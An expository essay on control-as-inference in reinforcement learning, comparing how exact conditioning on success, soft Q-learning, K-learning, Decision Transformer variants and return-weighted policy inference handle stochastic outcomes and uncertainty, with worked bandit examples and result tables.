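$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(\beta\, r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The scale $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature $\alpha$ in entropy regularization. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the rewards must be zero or negative. A designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. In episodes of fixed length, this subtraction does not change the resulting policy.

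Now take an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, and keep only the episodes in which every label is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an episode $\tau$ among them is

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) \propto \Big[p(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the environment produces these states in response to these actions, and the exponential gives more weight to episodes with a higher total reward. The inferred policy in state $s$ is the probability that the random agent took each action there, given that this step and all later ones have the label 1.

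The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let $m_t(s,a)$ be the probability that all labels from step $t$ onwards are 1 if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Apart from a constant for the number of actions,

$$m_t(s,a) = e^{\beta r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a) \sum_{a'} m_{t+1}(s',a').$$

Bayes' rule then gives each action a probability proportional to its $m_t(s,a)$. Taking logarithms, with $Q_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\log m_t$, yields

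$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, e^{\beta V_{t+1}(s')}, \qquad V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)},$$

and the policy is $\pi_t(a\mid s) = e^{\beta(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))}$.

If each action has only one possible next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which gives the *soft Bellman equation*, $Q_t = r + V_{t+1}(s')$. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in that $V$ is a smoothed maximum over actions. For two actions with values of 0.6 and 0.5, $V$ is 1.24 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.60 at $\beta = 100$. Levine shows that in such a deterministic environment, the inferred policy is exactly the one that maximizes reward plus entropy.

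### A fair coin that lands heads 73% of the time

This equivalence fails when outcomes are random. Rewards in Levine's model depend only on the state and the action, so pulling the coin arm has to cause a random transition to either a "heads" state worth 1 or a "tails" state worth 0.

Suppose the random agent chooses between the safe arm and the coin arm, with $\beta = 1$ and 1 subtracted from every reward. Heads then always gets the label 1, tails gets it with probability $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and the safe arm gets it with probability $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.670$. The coin arm's probability of getting the label is the average of 1 and 0.368, or 0.684. Given the label, the probability that the agent pulled the coin arm is 0.684 / (0.684 + 0.670), or 0.505. The inferred policy therefore pulls the arm with the lower mean slightly more than half the time. At $\beta = 5$ it pulls that arm 79% of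 the time.

The value 0.505 is correct for inferring which arm the random agent had pulled, but it is a poor guide to which arm to pull next because it partly reflects luck. Heads came up in 73% of the coin pulls labeled 1, but the next toss will be fair.

The coin arm's weight is the mean of the exponentiated reward, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$, where a method that ignored luck would use the exponential of the mean reward, $e^{\beta\mathbb{E}[X]}$. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the first is never smaller than the second, and the gap widens as the payoffs spread out. On the scale of rewards, the coin is worth

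$$C_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big],$$

which is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.86 at $\beta = 5$. Apart from sign conventions, this is the *entropic risk measure*. It is the sure payoff that an agent with an exponential utility function would accept in place of the gamble. For small $\beta$ it is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious instead of keen on risk. O'Donoghue notes that, apart from the plain average, exponential utility is the only kind for which the values of independent payoffs add up. A step-by-step recursion like Bellman's depends on that property. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses such an entropic recursion on purpose, with $\beta$ as the setting for the agent's attitude to risk.

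The match with risk-seeking control is close but not exact, because conventional risk-seeking control takes the best action at every step, whereas the recursion above takes the smoothed maximum. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that this difference makes it unclear which measure of performance the exact posterior optimizes in a random environment.

Levine explains the preference for risk by saying that the inference in effect lets the agent influence the environment, at a price. An identity makes this precise:

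$$C_\beta(X) = \max_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[X] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes, $q$ is any other, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. For the coin at $\beta = 1$, the best $q$ has a 73% chance of heads. It raises the average payoff to 0.73 but incurs a penalty of 0.11, leaving 0.62. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the same effect as next states that "conspire" to make good outcomes likelier. The penalty for a given departure from $p$ shrinks as $\beta$ grows, and in the limit the value of an arm is its best possible payoff. Raising $\beta$ brings the policy closer to optimal in a deterministic environment, but here it leads the agent to pull the coin arm every time.

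### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's remedy is to stop the conditioning from changing the environment. The aim is still a distribution over episodes that resembles the posterior, but only the actions may vary:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Replacing an exact posterior with the best match from a restricted family is called variational inference. A standard inequality for averages of logarithms (Jensen's) gives, up to a constant,

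$$\log P(O_{1:T}=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \beta\, r(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The transition probabilities have disappeared because they are the same in $q$ and in the original model. The policy that makes the right-hand side largest also maximizes the entropy-regularized return with $\alpha = 1/\beta$. Its recursion is

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

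with the average over next states now outside the exponential. The coin arm gets the weight $e^{0.5\beta}$, and the agent never prefers it to the safe arm.

| $\beta$ | Entropic value of the coin | Chance of heads, given success | Coin arm's probability, exact conditioning | Coin arm's probability, environment fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
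| 5 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

Levine calls the remedy "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from plain inference in a probabilistic model. The remedy also changes what the probabilities mean, since the policy is now the solution of an optimization problem and the 0.38 depends on the chosen $\beta$, as under entropy regularization.

### One unknown action

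An agent can hold the environment's probabilities fixed only if it knows them. While it is still learning, it must use its current averages, which are 0.5 for both the sealed arm and the coin arm. With all three arms and $\beta = 5$, the policy therefore pulls the safe arm 45% of the time and each of the others 27%. The posterior over optimal policies instead assigns probability zero to the coin arm and one half to each of the other two.

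O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, constructed a problem in which this error greatly hurts performance. There are $N$ actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and all the others give slightly less than 1 (0.999 in the simulations). The two cases are equally likely, and trying the second action once shows which one holds.

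The Bayes-optimal agent tries the second action immediately. If the reward is −2, the agent gets 3 less than the first action would have given. Otherwise its regret is 0, so its average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling instead samples at each turn whether the second action is better. If it is better, the agent delays trying it by one turn on average, for a regret of 1, and if it is worse, the agent eventually tries it anyway, for a regret of 3. The average regret is 2.

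Soft Q-learning, the learning algorithm that follows from the fixed-environment recursion, picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. The second action's estimate is 0, the average of 2 and −2, and every other action's is about 1. With ten actions and $\beta = 5$, the agent tries the second action about once in 1,300 turns, and raising $\beta$ makes this exponentially rarer. Regret is lowest with $\beta$ close to 0, where the agent picks almost uniformly, but it still grows in proportion to $N$. With 100 actions, an agent that picks uniformly makes 99 other picks on average before it tries the second action. Even if it acts perfectly from then on, its average regret is about 51.

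The agent already has accurate estimates of the nine or ninety-nine duller actions, so it has nothing to learn from them. They take up the probability because the formula doesn't include how much the agent knows about each action. Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that this "posterior" can underrate actions that may well be best and favour actions that certainly are not. In their chain of squares, soft Q-learning goes right about half the time on every square, so the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the chain's length. O'Donoghue and colleagues saw the same exponential growth in the exploration problem DeepSea, with both tables and neural networks.

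### Exponentiating beliefs

K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced two years earlier, keeps the exponential and applies it to different uncertainty. Let $Q^*(a)$ be an action's true average value, which the agent does not know. O'Donoghue and colleagues make the probability that the action is optimal proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(a))$, and then average over the agent's beliefs about $Q^*(a)$:

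$$\pi(a) \propto \mathbb{E}_{\text{beliefs}}\big[e^{\beta Q^*(a)}\big].$$

This is again a mean of exponentials, but the average is now over what the agent does not know about the environment, and random outcomes enter only through their mean. The agent is therefore risk-seeking about its own uncertainty and risk-neutral about randomness in the environment. The coin arm's mean is known, so its weight is $e^{0.5\beta}$, while the sealed arm's weight is $(e^{\beta}+1)/2$. The table shows the first pull under each method at $\beta = 5$.

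| | Safe arm | Coin arm | Sealed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning on success | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| K-learning | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Posterior over optimal policies | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Exact conditioning and soft Q-learning both give the coin arm too much probability, and neither distinguishes it from the sealed arm. K-learning distinguishes the two arms but still gives the coin arm too much probability.

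K-learning also sets $\beta$ itself, choosing the value that minimizes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Q^*(a)}]$, an upper bound on the average reward the agent would get if it knew the best arm. For the three arms, this $\beta$ is about 6.7, and the agent opens the sealed arm with probability 0.83. Once it has looked inside, it knows every average, so the best $\beta$ is infinite and it takes the best arm from then on. In the problem with one unknown action, O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that $\beta$ is about 10.2 and the agent tries the second action with probability 0.94. The regret is at most 2.2, however many actions there are.

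For problems with several steps, K-learning uses the soft recursion with one extra term:

$$K(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2\,n(s,a)} + \sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^K(s').$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ are the agent's averages for the reward and the transition probabilities, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma$ is a constant, and $V^K$ is the smoothed maximum of $K$. The extra term is $\beta/2$ times a variance, as in the approximation to the entropic risk measure, but here it is the variance of the agent's estimate, which shrinks each time the agent tries the action in that state.

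O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove a link to the true posterior:

$$V^K(s) \ge \mathbb{E}[V^*(s)] + \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{best}} \,\|\, \pi^K\big),$$

where $P_{\text{best}}$ is the probability of each action being the best one in state $s$. The divergence would be infinite if K-learning gave zero probability to an action that might be best, so it never does. Its Bayesian regret bound matched, up to logarithms, the best one then available for Thompson sampling under the same assumptions.

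### The case for the framework

O'Donoghue and colleagues say control as inference is so popular, despite failing on a problem this small, because its algorithms are easy to implement, work well with neural networks, and perform extremely well on tasks where exploration is not the hard part. For example, a robot whose ordinary random movements already reveal most of what matters gains little from tracking its uncertainty precisely.

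Levine mostly argues that the framework is useful for design. Once a control problem is written as an inference problem, researchers can apply the many existing approximate inference methods to it. By restricting $q$, they can also limit the policy to a certain family of distributions or make it depend on only part of the state. Running the inference in reverse helps them infer a reward function from observed behaviour. None of these uses requires the labels to mean anything. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept this reading, in which the "probabilities" are dummy variables that help to derive an algorithm.

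They object to the vocabulary, since "optimality" and "posterior" suggest that the agent has worked out what its data imply about the best action. In Levine's model, the evidence is the invented labels, and data affect the result only through estimates of the rewards and transitions.

Mathematically, a designer can include beliefs in the state. The resulting Bayes-adaptive MDP has known transition probabilities, so the fixed-environment recursion applies to it, and at high $\beta$ its solution approaches the plan that opens the sealed arm first. But this doesn't make that plan any easier to compute. Relatedly, O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning was always an inference problem over the agent's future actions and observations.

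### Asking for a high return

Some methods condition on success without invented labels. The best known, *Decision Transformer* (2021), trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on recorded episodes. At each step the network receives the past states and actions, together with the return the agent went on to collect, and learns to predict the action. The designer then enters a high target return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts.

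In a random environment, this fails in the same way as exact conditioning. Suppose the records contain equal numbers of pulls of the safe arm and the coin arm. Only the coin arm returned 1, so an agent with a target of 1 pulls it every time and averages 0.5. With a target of 0.6, it pulls the safe arm and gets 0.6. More data would not help, because every return of 1 would still come from the coin arm.

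Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a similar gamble. One of three actions always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 about half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. Among the records with a return of 1, two thirds contain the sure action and the other third contain the gamble. An agent that imitates these records averages −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by choosing the sure action. They note that standard tests had hidden the problem because most of the Atari games and simulated robots in them are deterministic or nearly so.

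The inferred policy also depends on how often the earlier agent chose each action. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) examines two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where the earlier agent pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. Successes from each arm make up 9% of all pulls (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses each arm half the time and earns 0.5 on average. This even split doesn't reflect uncertainty about which arm is better, because after 1,000 pulls an agent that compared the arms' average rewards would have almost no doubt.

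According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such methods provably find the best policy when the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to one optimal action. In practice the target may have little influence. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) tested targets up to 200 above and below the median throughput and found no clear correlation between the requested and achieved results. In that test, though, randomness in the recorded actions seemed to do more harm than randomness in the goods retrieved from storage.

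### Taking luck out of the target

Paster and colleagues prove that, with perfect learning from unlimited records, an agent achieves a target consistently if and only if knowing the target gives no extra information about the environment's next state, given the history so far. The average return of episodes that pulled the coin arm meets this condition, but a return of 1 from that arm does not, because knowing that return means knowing how the coin landed.

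Their method, ESPER, replaces returns with averages of this kind:

1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, while a second network tries to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. The first network learns to make the clusters useless for this prediction and still informative about the actions.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and the cluster's average return.

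Ideally, each arm would be its own cluster, with an average of 0.6 for the safe arm and 0.5 for the coin arm, so requesting the highest available value would lead to the safe arm.

Paster and colleagues tested the method on the gamble, on Connect Four against an opponent that avoids the rightmost column 20% of the time, and on a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average result over three training runs, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is an established method that estimates action values pessimistically.

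| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The accompanying discussion gives the Decision Transformer's limit in Connect Four as 0.2 instead of 0.8. In one comparison, the return-conditioned agent did no better with 5 million recorded frames than with 5% of them, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested values with the larger dataset. CQL scored perfectly on the gamble, which shows that averaging over outcomes is enough there, even without clusters. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

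Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not handle randomness in the rewards, and that it would merge two quite different behaviours with the same average return into one policy. Their method conditions the policy on a learned summary $z$ of the episode's future. They constrain $z$ to carry no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history, the state and the action already provide, so it can describe what the agent will do but not random outcomes in the environment. To act, the agent samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the policy on the value with the highest estimate.

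If the constraint holds and learning is exact, the predicted return of each $z$ provably equals the return the agent gets. However, the best available $z$ may still describe a mediocre policy if the data contain nothing better. On the two arms, the constrained method came close to the best possible average. On FrozenLake, a grid game with slippery moves, all methods did similarly when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, the Decision Transformer barely outperformed plain imitation, while the constrained method still learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, the gains were less uniform and tended to be larger on the harder tasks.

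Later work mostly changes the target. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recorded episodes so that the targets remain valid in games with random transitions. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) points out that in a random environment the best achievable return cannot be read directly from the records, and proposes estimating it, for instance by quantile regression. The choice of estimate matters because a high quantile of the coin arm's raw payoffs is 1, and using that as the target would again count luck as good choice.

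### Success in proportion to reward

Conditioning on success does not always favour gambles. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the plainest version, in which a system collects episodes under some policy $\pi_0$, keeps the successful ones and imitates their actions. If success is all or nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_+(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

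where $Q$ is the probability of success after action $a$ and $V$ is the probability of success from that state on average. The new policy still learns from lucky episodes, but each action's weight is proportional to its average success, with no exponential. Russo proves that the new policy is never worse than the old one. For returns between 0 and 1, one can mark each episode as a success with a probability equal to its return. Starting from an even split, the safe arm then gets 0.6 / 1.1, or 0.55, and the coin arm 0.45.

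Replacing this rule with a threshold, such as "keep every episode that returned more than 0.8", can speed up learning or reverse it. In Russo's example with 100 arms, one arm gives a reward close to 0.9 almost every time, and the other 99 average 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The good arm's reward exceeds 0.8 with a probability of about 0.92, against 0.30 for a typical volatile arm (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), so this threshold favours the good arm more strongly than the proportional rule does. With a threshold of 0.99, the probabilities are 0.015 for the good arm and 0.064 for the volatile arm, so the same procedure favours the volatile arms.

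The proportional rule is slow when actions differ little. With two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the average success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the rule still leads to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes takes, even in random environments. Between the safe arm and the coin arm, it raises the safe arm's share to 0.86 after 10 rounds and 0.99 after 25. Repeating exact exponential conditioning at $\beta = 1$, with each round's policy as the starting point for the next, instead raises the coin arm's share, which reaches 0.88 after 100 rounds.

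Brun and Sun's result assumes exact success probabilities, so an agent that estimates them from a few episodes still has the problem of the unknown action. Even with unlimited data, if the starting policy never opens the sealed arm, that arm's share stays at zero in every round.

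## Weighting whole policies by their expected return

Success conditioning reweights actions one state at a time, according to how often things went well afterwards. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, puts the weight on whole policies instead. The agent knows its MDP, or at least has a simulator of it, and every deterministic policy gets a probability that grows exponentially with its expected return:

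$$p(\pi) = \frac{e^{J(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{J(\pi')}}.$$

Tolpin calls the return-weighted policy distribution a posterior over policies. The policy with the highest expected return has the highest probability in this distribution.

Because $J(\pi)$ already averages over lucky and unlucky episodes, luck cannot raise a policy's weight. For one pull of the safe arm or the coin arm, the weights are $e^{0.6}$ and $e^{0.5}$, so the coin arm has probability 0.475, compared with 0.505 under exact conditioning on success.

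Tolpin separates three things that other methods tend to mix together. Randomness in the environment comes from the simulator, and the agent samples it but never infers it. Uncertainty about the best behaviour, which Tolpin calls epistemic, is the spread of $p(\pi)$. Random actions arise when the agent draws from $p(\pi)$. Tolpin excludes stochastic policies to keep the last two separate, since a distribution over policies that each act randomly would mix them.

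### Older versions of the same weights

Wingate, Goodman and colleagues used the formula earlier, in *Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors*, where they multiplied $e^{J(\pi)}$ by a prior over policies. In a maze, the prior might favour moving north, or favour one direction without specifying which, so that success in one part of the maze biases the search elsewhere. A random walk through policy space then samples from the product, and they take the best policy it finds. The distribution guides a search, so its spread does not need an interpretation.

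Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, reached the same weights from an optimization problem. They look for a distribution $q$ over policy parameters $\theta$ that has a high average return without straying far from a default distribution $q_0$:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_q[J(\theta)] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_0), \qquad \text{with solution}\quad q(\theta) \propto q_0(\theta)\,e^{J(\theta)/\alpha}.$$

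Liu and colleagues train several policies at once, each with its own policy gradient and a term that pushes it away from the others. On a pole swing-up task, their best policy reached a return of 427, while the best of several independently trained policies reached 391. They describe $\alpha$ as a temperature that controls how strongly the method explores. Tolpin's formula is the case where $\alpha = 1$ and every deterministic policy is equally likely a priori.

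### Particles that carry policies

There are usually too many deterministic policies to list, so Tolpin approximates the distribution. A neural network $q(a \mid s)$ proposes actions, and a method called variational sequential Monte Carlo trains it in repeated sweeps. One sweep works like this:

1. Ten simulated copies of the agent, called particles, start in the initial state.
2. When a particle reaches a state for the first time, it draws an action from $q$ and stores it. On every return to that state it repeats the stored action, so each particle follows a deterministic policy that it fills in as it goes.
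3. The simulator produces the next state. If two particles take the same action in the same state for the same $k$-th time, they get the same result.
4. Each particle's weight is $e^{r}$ for the reward $r$, times $1/|A|$ divided by $q(a \mid s)$ if the action was newly drawn, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The division corrects for the network's habit of proposing some actions more often than others.
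5. When the weights become too uneven, the procedure copies heavy particles, along with their stored actions, and drops light ones.

After the sweep, training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of the product of the average weights at each step.

Because the particles share transitions in step 3, no particle gains weight through lucky transitions of its own. Tolpin tested this on a small grid. The agent starts directly below a swamp worth −5, and a goal worth +5 lies immediately to the right of the swamp. Half of all moves go where the agent intends, and a quarter slip to each side. The short route goes right and then up, and its first move has a one-in-four chance of ending in the swamp. Moving down first avoids that risk. With shared transitions, the trained policy mostly moved down. When each particle had its own transitions, the agent often went right, with a lower average return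 and a lower chance of reaching the goal. In that case the procedure inferred favourable slips along with the policy, which is the same optimism that arises in exact conditioning.

Sharing the random outcomes among particles reduces this effect but doesn't quite remove it. Suppose the agent pulls either the safe arm or the coin arm once, with all rewards multiplied by five. The formula gives the coin arm a probability of 0.38. A single particle would reproduce that figure, but with a very large number of particles the network's best setting is about 0.48 if they share the toss and 0.84 if they toss separately. Sharing leaves a gap because the coin lands either heads or tails in each sweep, so the particles compare policies under that one outcome, and the averaging over outcomes happens only across sweeps.

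The sweep also departs from the formula in states that the agent seldom reaches. Suppose a fair coin toss places the agent in one of two rooms, and in each room one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Pressing the good button in the first room raises a policy's expected return by only 0.5, so the formula gives that button a probability of 0.62. In a sweep, the weights of the particles that land in the room reflect the full difference of 1, so the probability is 0.73. With a hundred equally likely rooms, the formula gives 0.5025 and the sweep still gives 0.73. Taken literally, weighting by expected return makes an agent act almost at random in states it rarely reaches, even if the stakes there are high, so the trained network behaves more sensibly than the formula it approximates.

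### A state that comes back

In a one-step problem, the return-weighted distribution and entropy regularization with $\alpha = 1$ give identical probabilities. The probabilities differ when a state can recur. In Tolpin's example, the better action has probability 0.73 under the return-weighted distribution and 0.55 under entropy regularization.

The same figures come from a single state that the agent visits five times, where one action pays 0.2 more than the other at every visit. A deterministic policy makes one choice for all five visits, so the two policies differ by 1 in return, and the better one gets

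$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+1} \approx 0.73.$$

Entropy regularization pays for randomness afresh at each visit, and weighs it against a gain of only 0.2:

$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+1} \approx 0.55.$$

With twenty visits, the first number rises to 0.98 and the second does not change. Policy weighting therefore depends on how much a choice matters over a whole episode. But the agent knew from the start which action was better, so a longer episode adds no information about that.

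### Against Soft Actor-Critic

In the paper's first version, from February 2026, Tolpin compared the method with the entropy-regularized algorithm Soft Actor-Critic on four kinds of problem. Tolpin trained each method 25 times per problem and evaluated each resulting policy on 10,000 episodes. The policy method trained for 50,000 sweeps and Soft Actor-Critic for a million steps, both at a temperature of 1 unless stated otherwise.

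The first problems were four-by-four grids in which 80% of moves succeed. When gravel that carried a penalty filled the centre, the trained policy kept to the edges and retained more than one route around it. Without step 5, which copies and drops particles, the results were similar but varied much more between runs. With a single particle, training consistently produced a policy with a much lower return.

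On these grids, the two methods earned similar returns but behaved differently at the walls. Soft Actor-Critic sometimes aims at a wall, because that adds entropy and reduces the return only slightly when it can choose again at the next step. A particle that aims at a wall from a given square does so every time it comes back to that square.

Blackjack has few states, so Tolpin could compute its optimal policy exactly. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

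| Policy | Average return | Loss | Draw | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inference | −0.19 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, $\alpha = 1$ | −0.32 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, $\alpha = 0.01$ | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Optimal | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

At equal temperature, policy inference clearly does better, though it still loses nearly four times as much per hand as the optimal policy. Tolpin takes the gap between the methods as support for the view that posterior uncertainty and entropy-driven randomness are different things. But part of the gap probably has a simpler cause. Soft Actor-Critic receives a bonus of up to 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) for every decision between two actions, so it gains by prolonging a hand whose reward is at most 1. The policy sweep gives no bonus for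 an even choice and penalizes any other, so prolonging a hand brings no such gain.

The lower rows also show how much the results depend on the size of the rewards. Dividing $\alpha$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten, so the three Soft Actor-Critic settings are the same game with rewards 1, 10 and 100 times as large, although the last one also had five times as much training.

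In Triangle Tireworld the agent drives through a network of roads where a tyre may go flat at any move, and only some places have a spare. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for getting stuck and −0.1 for each step. Soft Actor-Critic had the higher average return on seven of the ten maps and policy inference on three, mostly by small margins. Soft Actor-Critic averaged 1.33 on the easiest map and −5.07 on the hardest, compared with 1.07 and −4.89 for policy inference. Policy inference never ran out of time, whereas Soft Actor-Critic did so in up to 3% of episodes on the larger maps.

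Tireworld's larger rewards may explain why the methods are closer there than in Blackjack. A policy that succeeds in one more episode out of ten gains 2 in expected return, which multiplies its weight by 7.4. The same improvement in Blackjack gains 0.2 and multiplies the weight by 1.2. If Tireworld's rewards were 1 and −1, its policies would be as hard to tell apart as Blackjack's.

In the last problem, Academic Advising, a student chooses courses until a degree is complete, with a chance of failing each one. Soft Actor-Critic had a better average than policy inference on all three instances that both methods could reliably solve (−48.6 against −65.2 on the first). Policy inference had more extreme results. On the first instance, it averaged −178 in the worst 5% of episodes, against −97 for Soft Actor-Critic, and −18 in the best 5%, against −22. Tolpin interprets the wider spread as a sign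 that policy inference maintains uncertainty over long plans. The spread could just as well come from a policy that still makes random choices that lower its return, and it wouldn't benefit a student with a known curriculum.

### A spread that no data can shrink

The agent has nothing to learn about its environment in any of these problems. Tolpin computed the best policy for Blackjack, but the return-weighted distribution was still wide. Running more sweeps gives a more accurate estimate of that width but does not reduce it.

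The slippery corridor with known wiring has eight deterministic policies, one for each combination of "up" and "down" on its three squares. The best one presses "down" everywhere. The table applies Tolpin's formula to this corridor, with the goal worth 1, 10 or 100 points.

| Points for the goal | Return-weighted probability of "always down" | Chance that a drawn policy reaches the goal | Posterior over optimal policies: "always down" |
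|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.99 | 1 |

The corridor, the slips and the agent's knowledge are the same in every row. Changing only the unit of reward moves the agent from an apparently vague opinion to near certainty.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, while softmax and entropy-regularized policies depend on the scale. Each candidate environment therefore keeps its best policy when rewards are rescaled, so the posterior probability that a policy is best also stays the same, provided the agent's beliefs about the environments don't change. For example, an agent that has pressed "down" once and moved down gives "always down" a 0.9 probability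 of being the best policy whether the reward for reaching the goal is 1 or 100.

The size of the environment matters as well as the scale of the rewards, because the formula spreads its probability over so many policies. Take a four-by-four grid without slips, with a goal worth 5 in the corner opposite the start and no other rewards. There are 20 shortest routes, and a policy chosen uniformly at random follows one of them with a probability of about 0.005. Weighting by $e^5$ gives these policies a total weight of 0.72. Half of all policies walk into a wall on the first square and never leave it, and their total weight stays at 0.5. So for every 72 draws that take a shortest route, 50 stay in the starting corner. With a goal worth 10, the ratio of shortest routes to staying in the corner is about 215 to 1.

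### Uncertain preferences

Tolpin answers that the spread expresses uncertainty about the agent's own preferences. Rewards encode how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, so small differences in reward mean that it hardly cares or isn't sure which it prefers. Each policy drawn from the distribution would then be optimal for one version of those preferences, and the resulting random behaviour is "optimal under preference uncertainty". On this view the dependence on reward scale is intended. Tolpin advises against multiplying the rewards to concentrate the distribution on fewer policies, because that changes what the problem means.

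Suppose we add a random number to each policy's expected return, drawn independently for every policy from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). By a standard result about random choice, the probability that a policy then has the highest total is exactly $p(\pi)$. So there is a consistent set of beliefs under which Tolpin's distribution gives the probability that each policy is the best one.

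Those beliefs are odd, though. Every episode in the corridor ends at the goal or at the dead end, so if the agent were unsure which ending it preferred, the only candidates for the best policy would be "always down" and "always up", since one reaches the goal most often and the other least often. With a goal worth 1, the return-weighted distribution gives 74% of its probability to the other six policies, which press "down" on some squares and "up" on others. No preference between the two endings makes any of them best. The beliefs make sense only if the agent might prefer a particular pattern of button presses regardless of where it leads.

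It is also unclear where the scale of the rewards should come from. In the usual theory of rational choice, a person who compares gambles by expected reward makes the same choices if all rewards are ten times as large. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons determine the scale only up to a positive multiple, whereas noisy comparisons can determine it fully if the noise follows the exponential rule. If someone chose the goal over the dead end 73% of the time, that could justify a difference of 1, but a designer who picks 1 for convenience has no such evidence.

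Five years earlier, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, had themselves called the motivation for exponential weights unclear. In their example, Alice goes to one bar on 55% of evenings and to another on 45%. A softmax model explains this with a reward difference of 0.2 and treats the 45% as error. Tolpin and Dobkin reply that it is not error, because Alice sometimes wants a crowd and sometimes a quiet place to read. They proposed stating such preferences directly as probabilities, without rewards. Their case for random behaviour is good, but it rests on a liking for variety, which a person can have without being unsure about anything.

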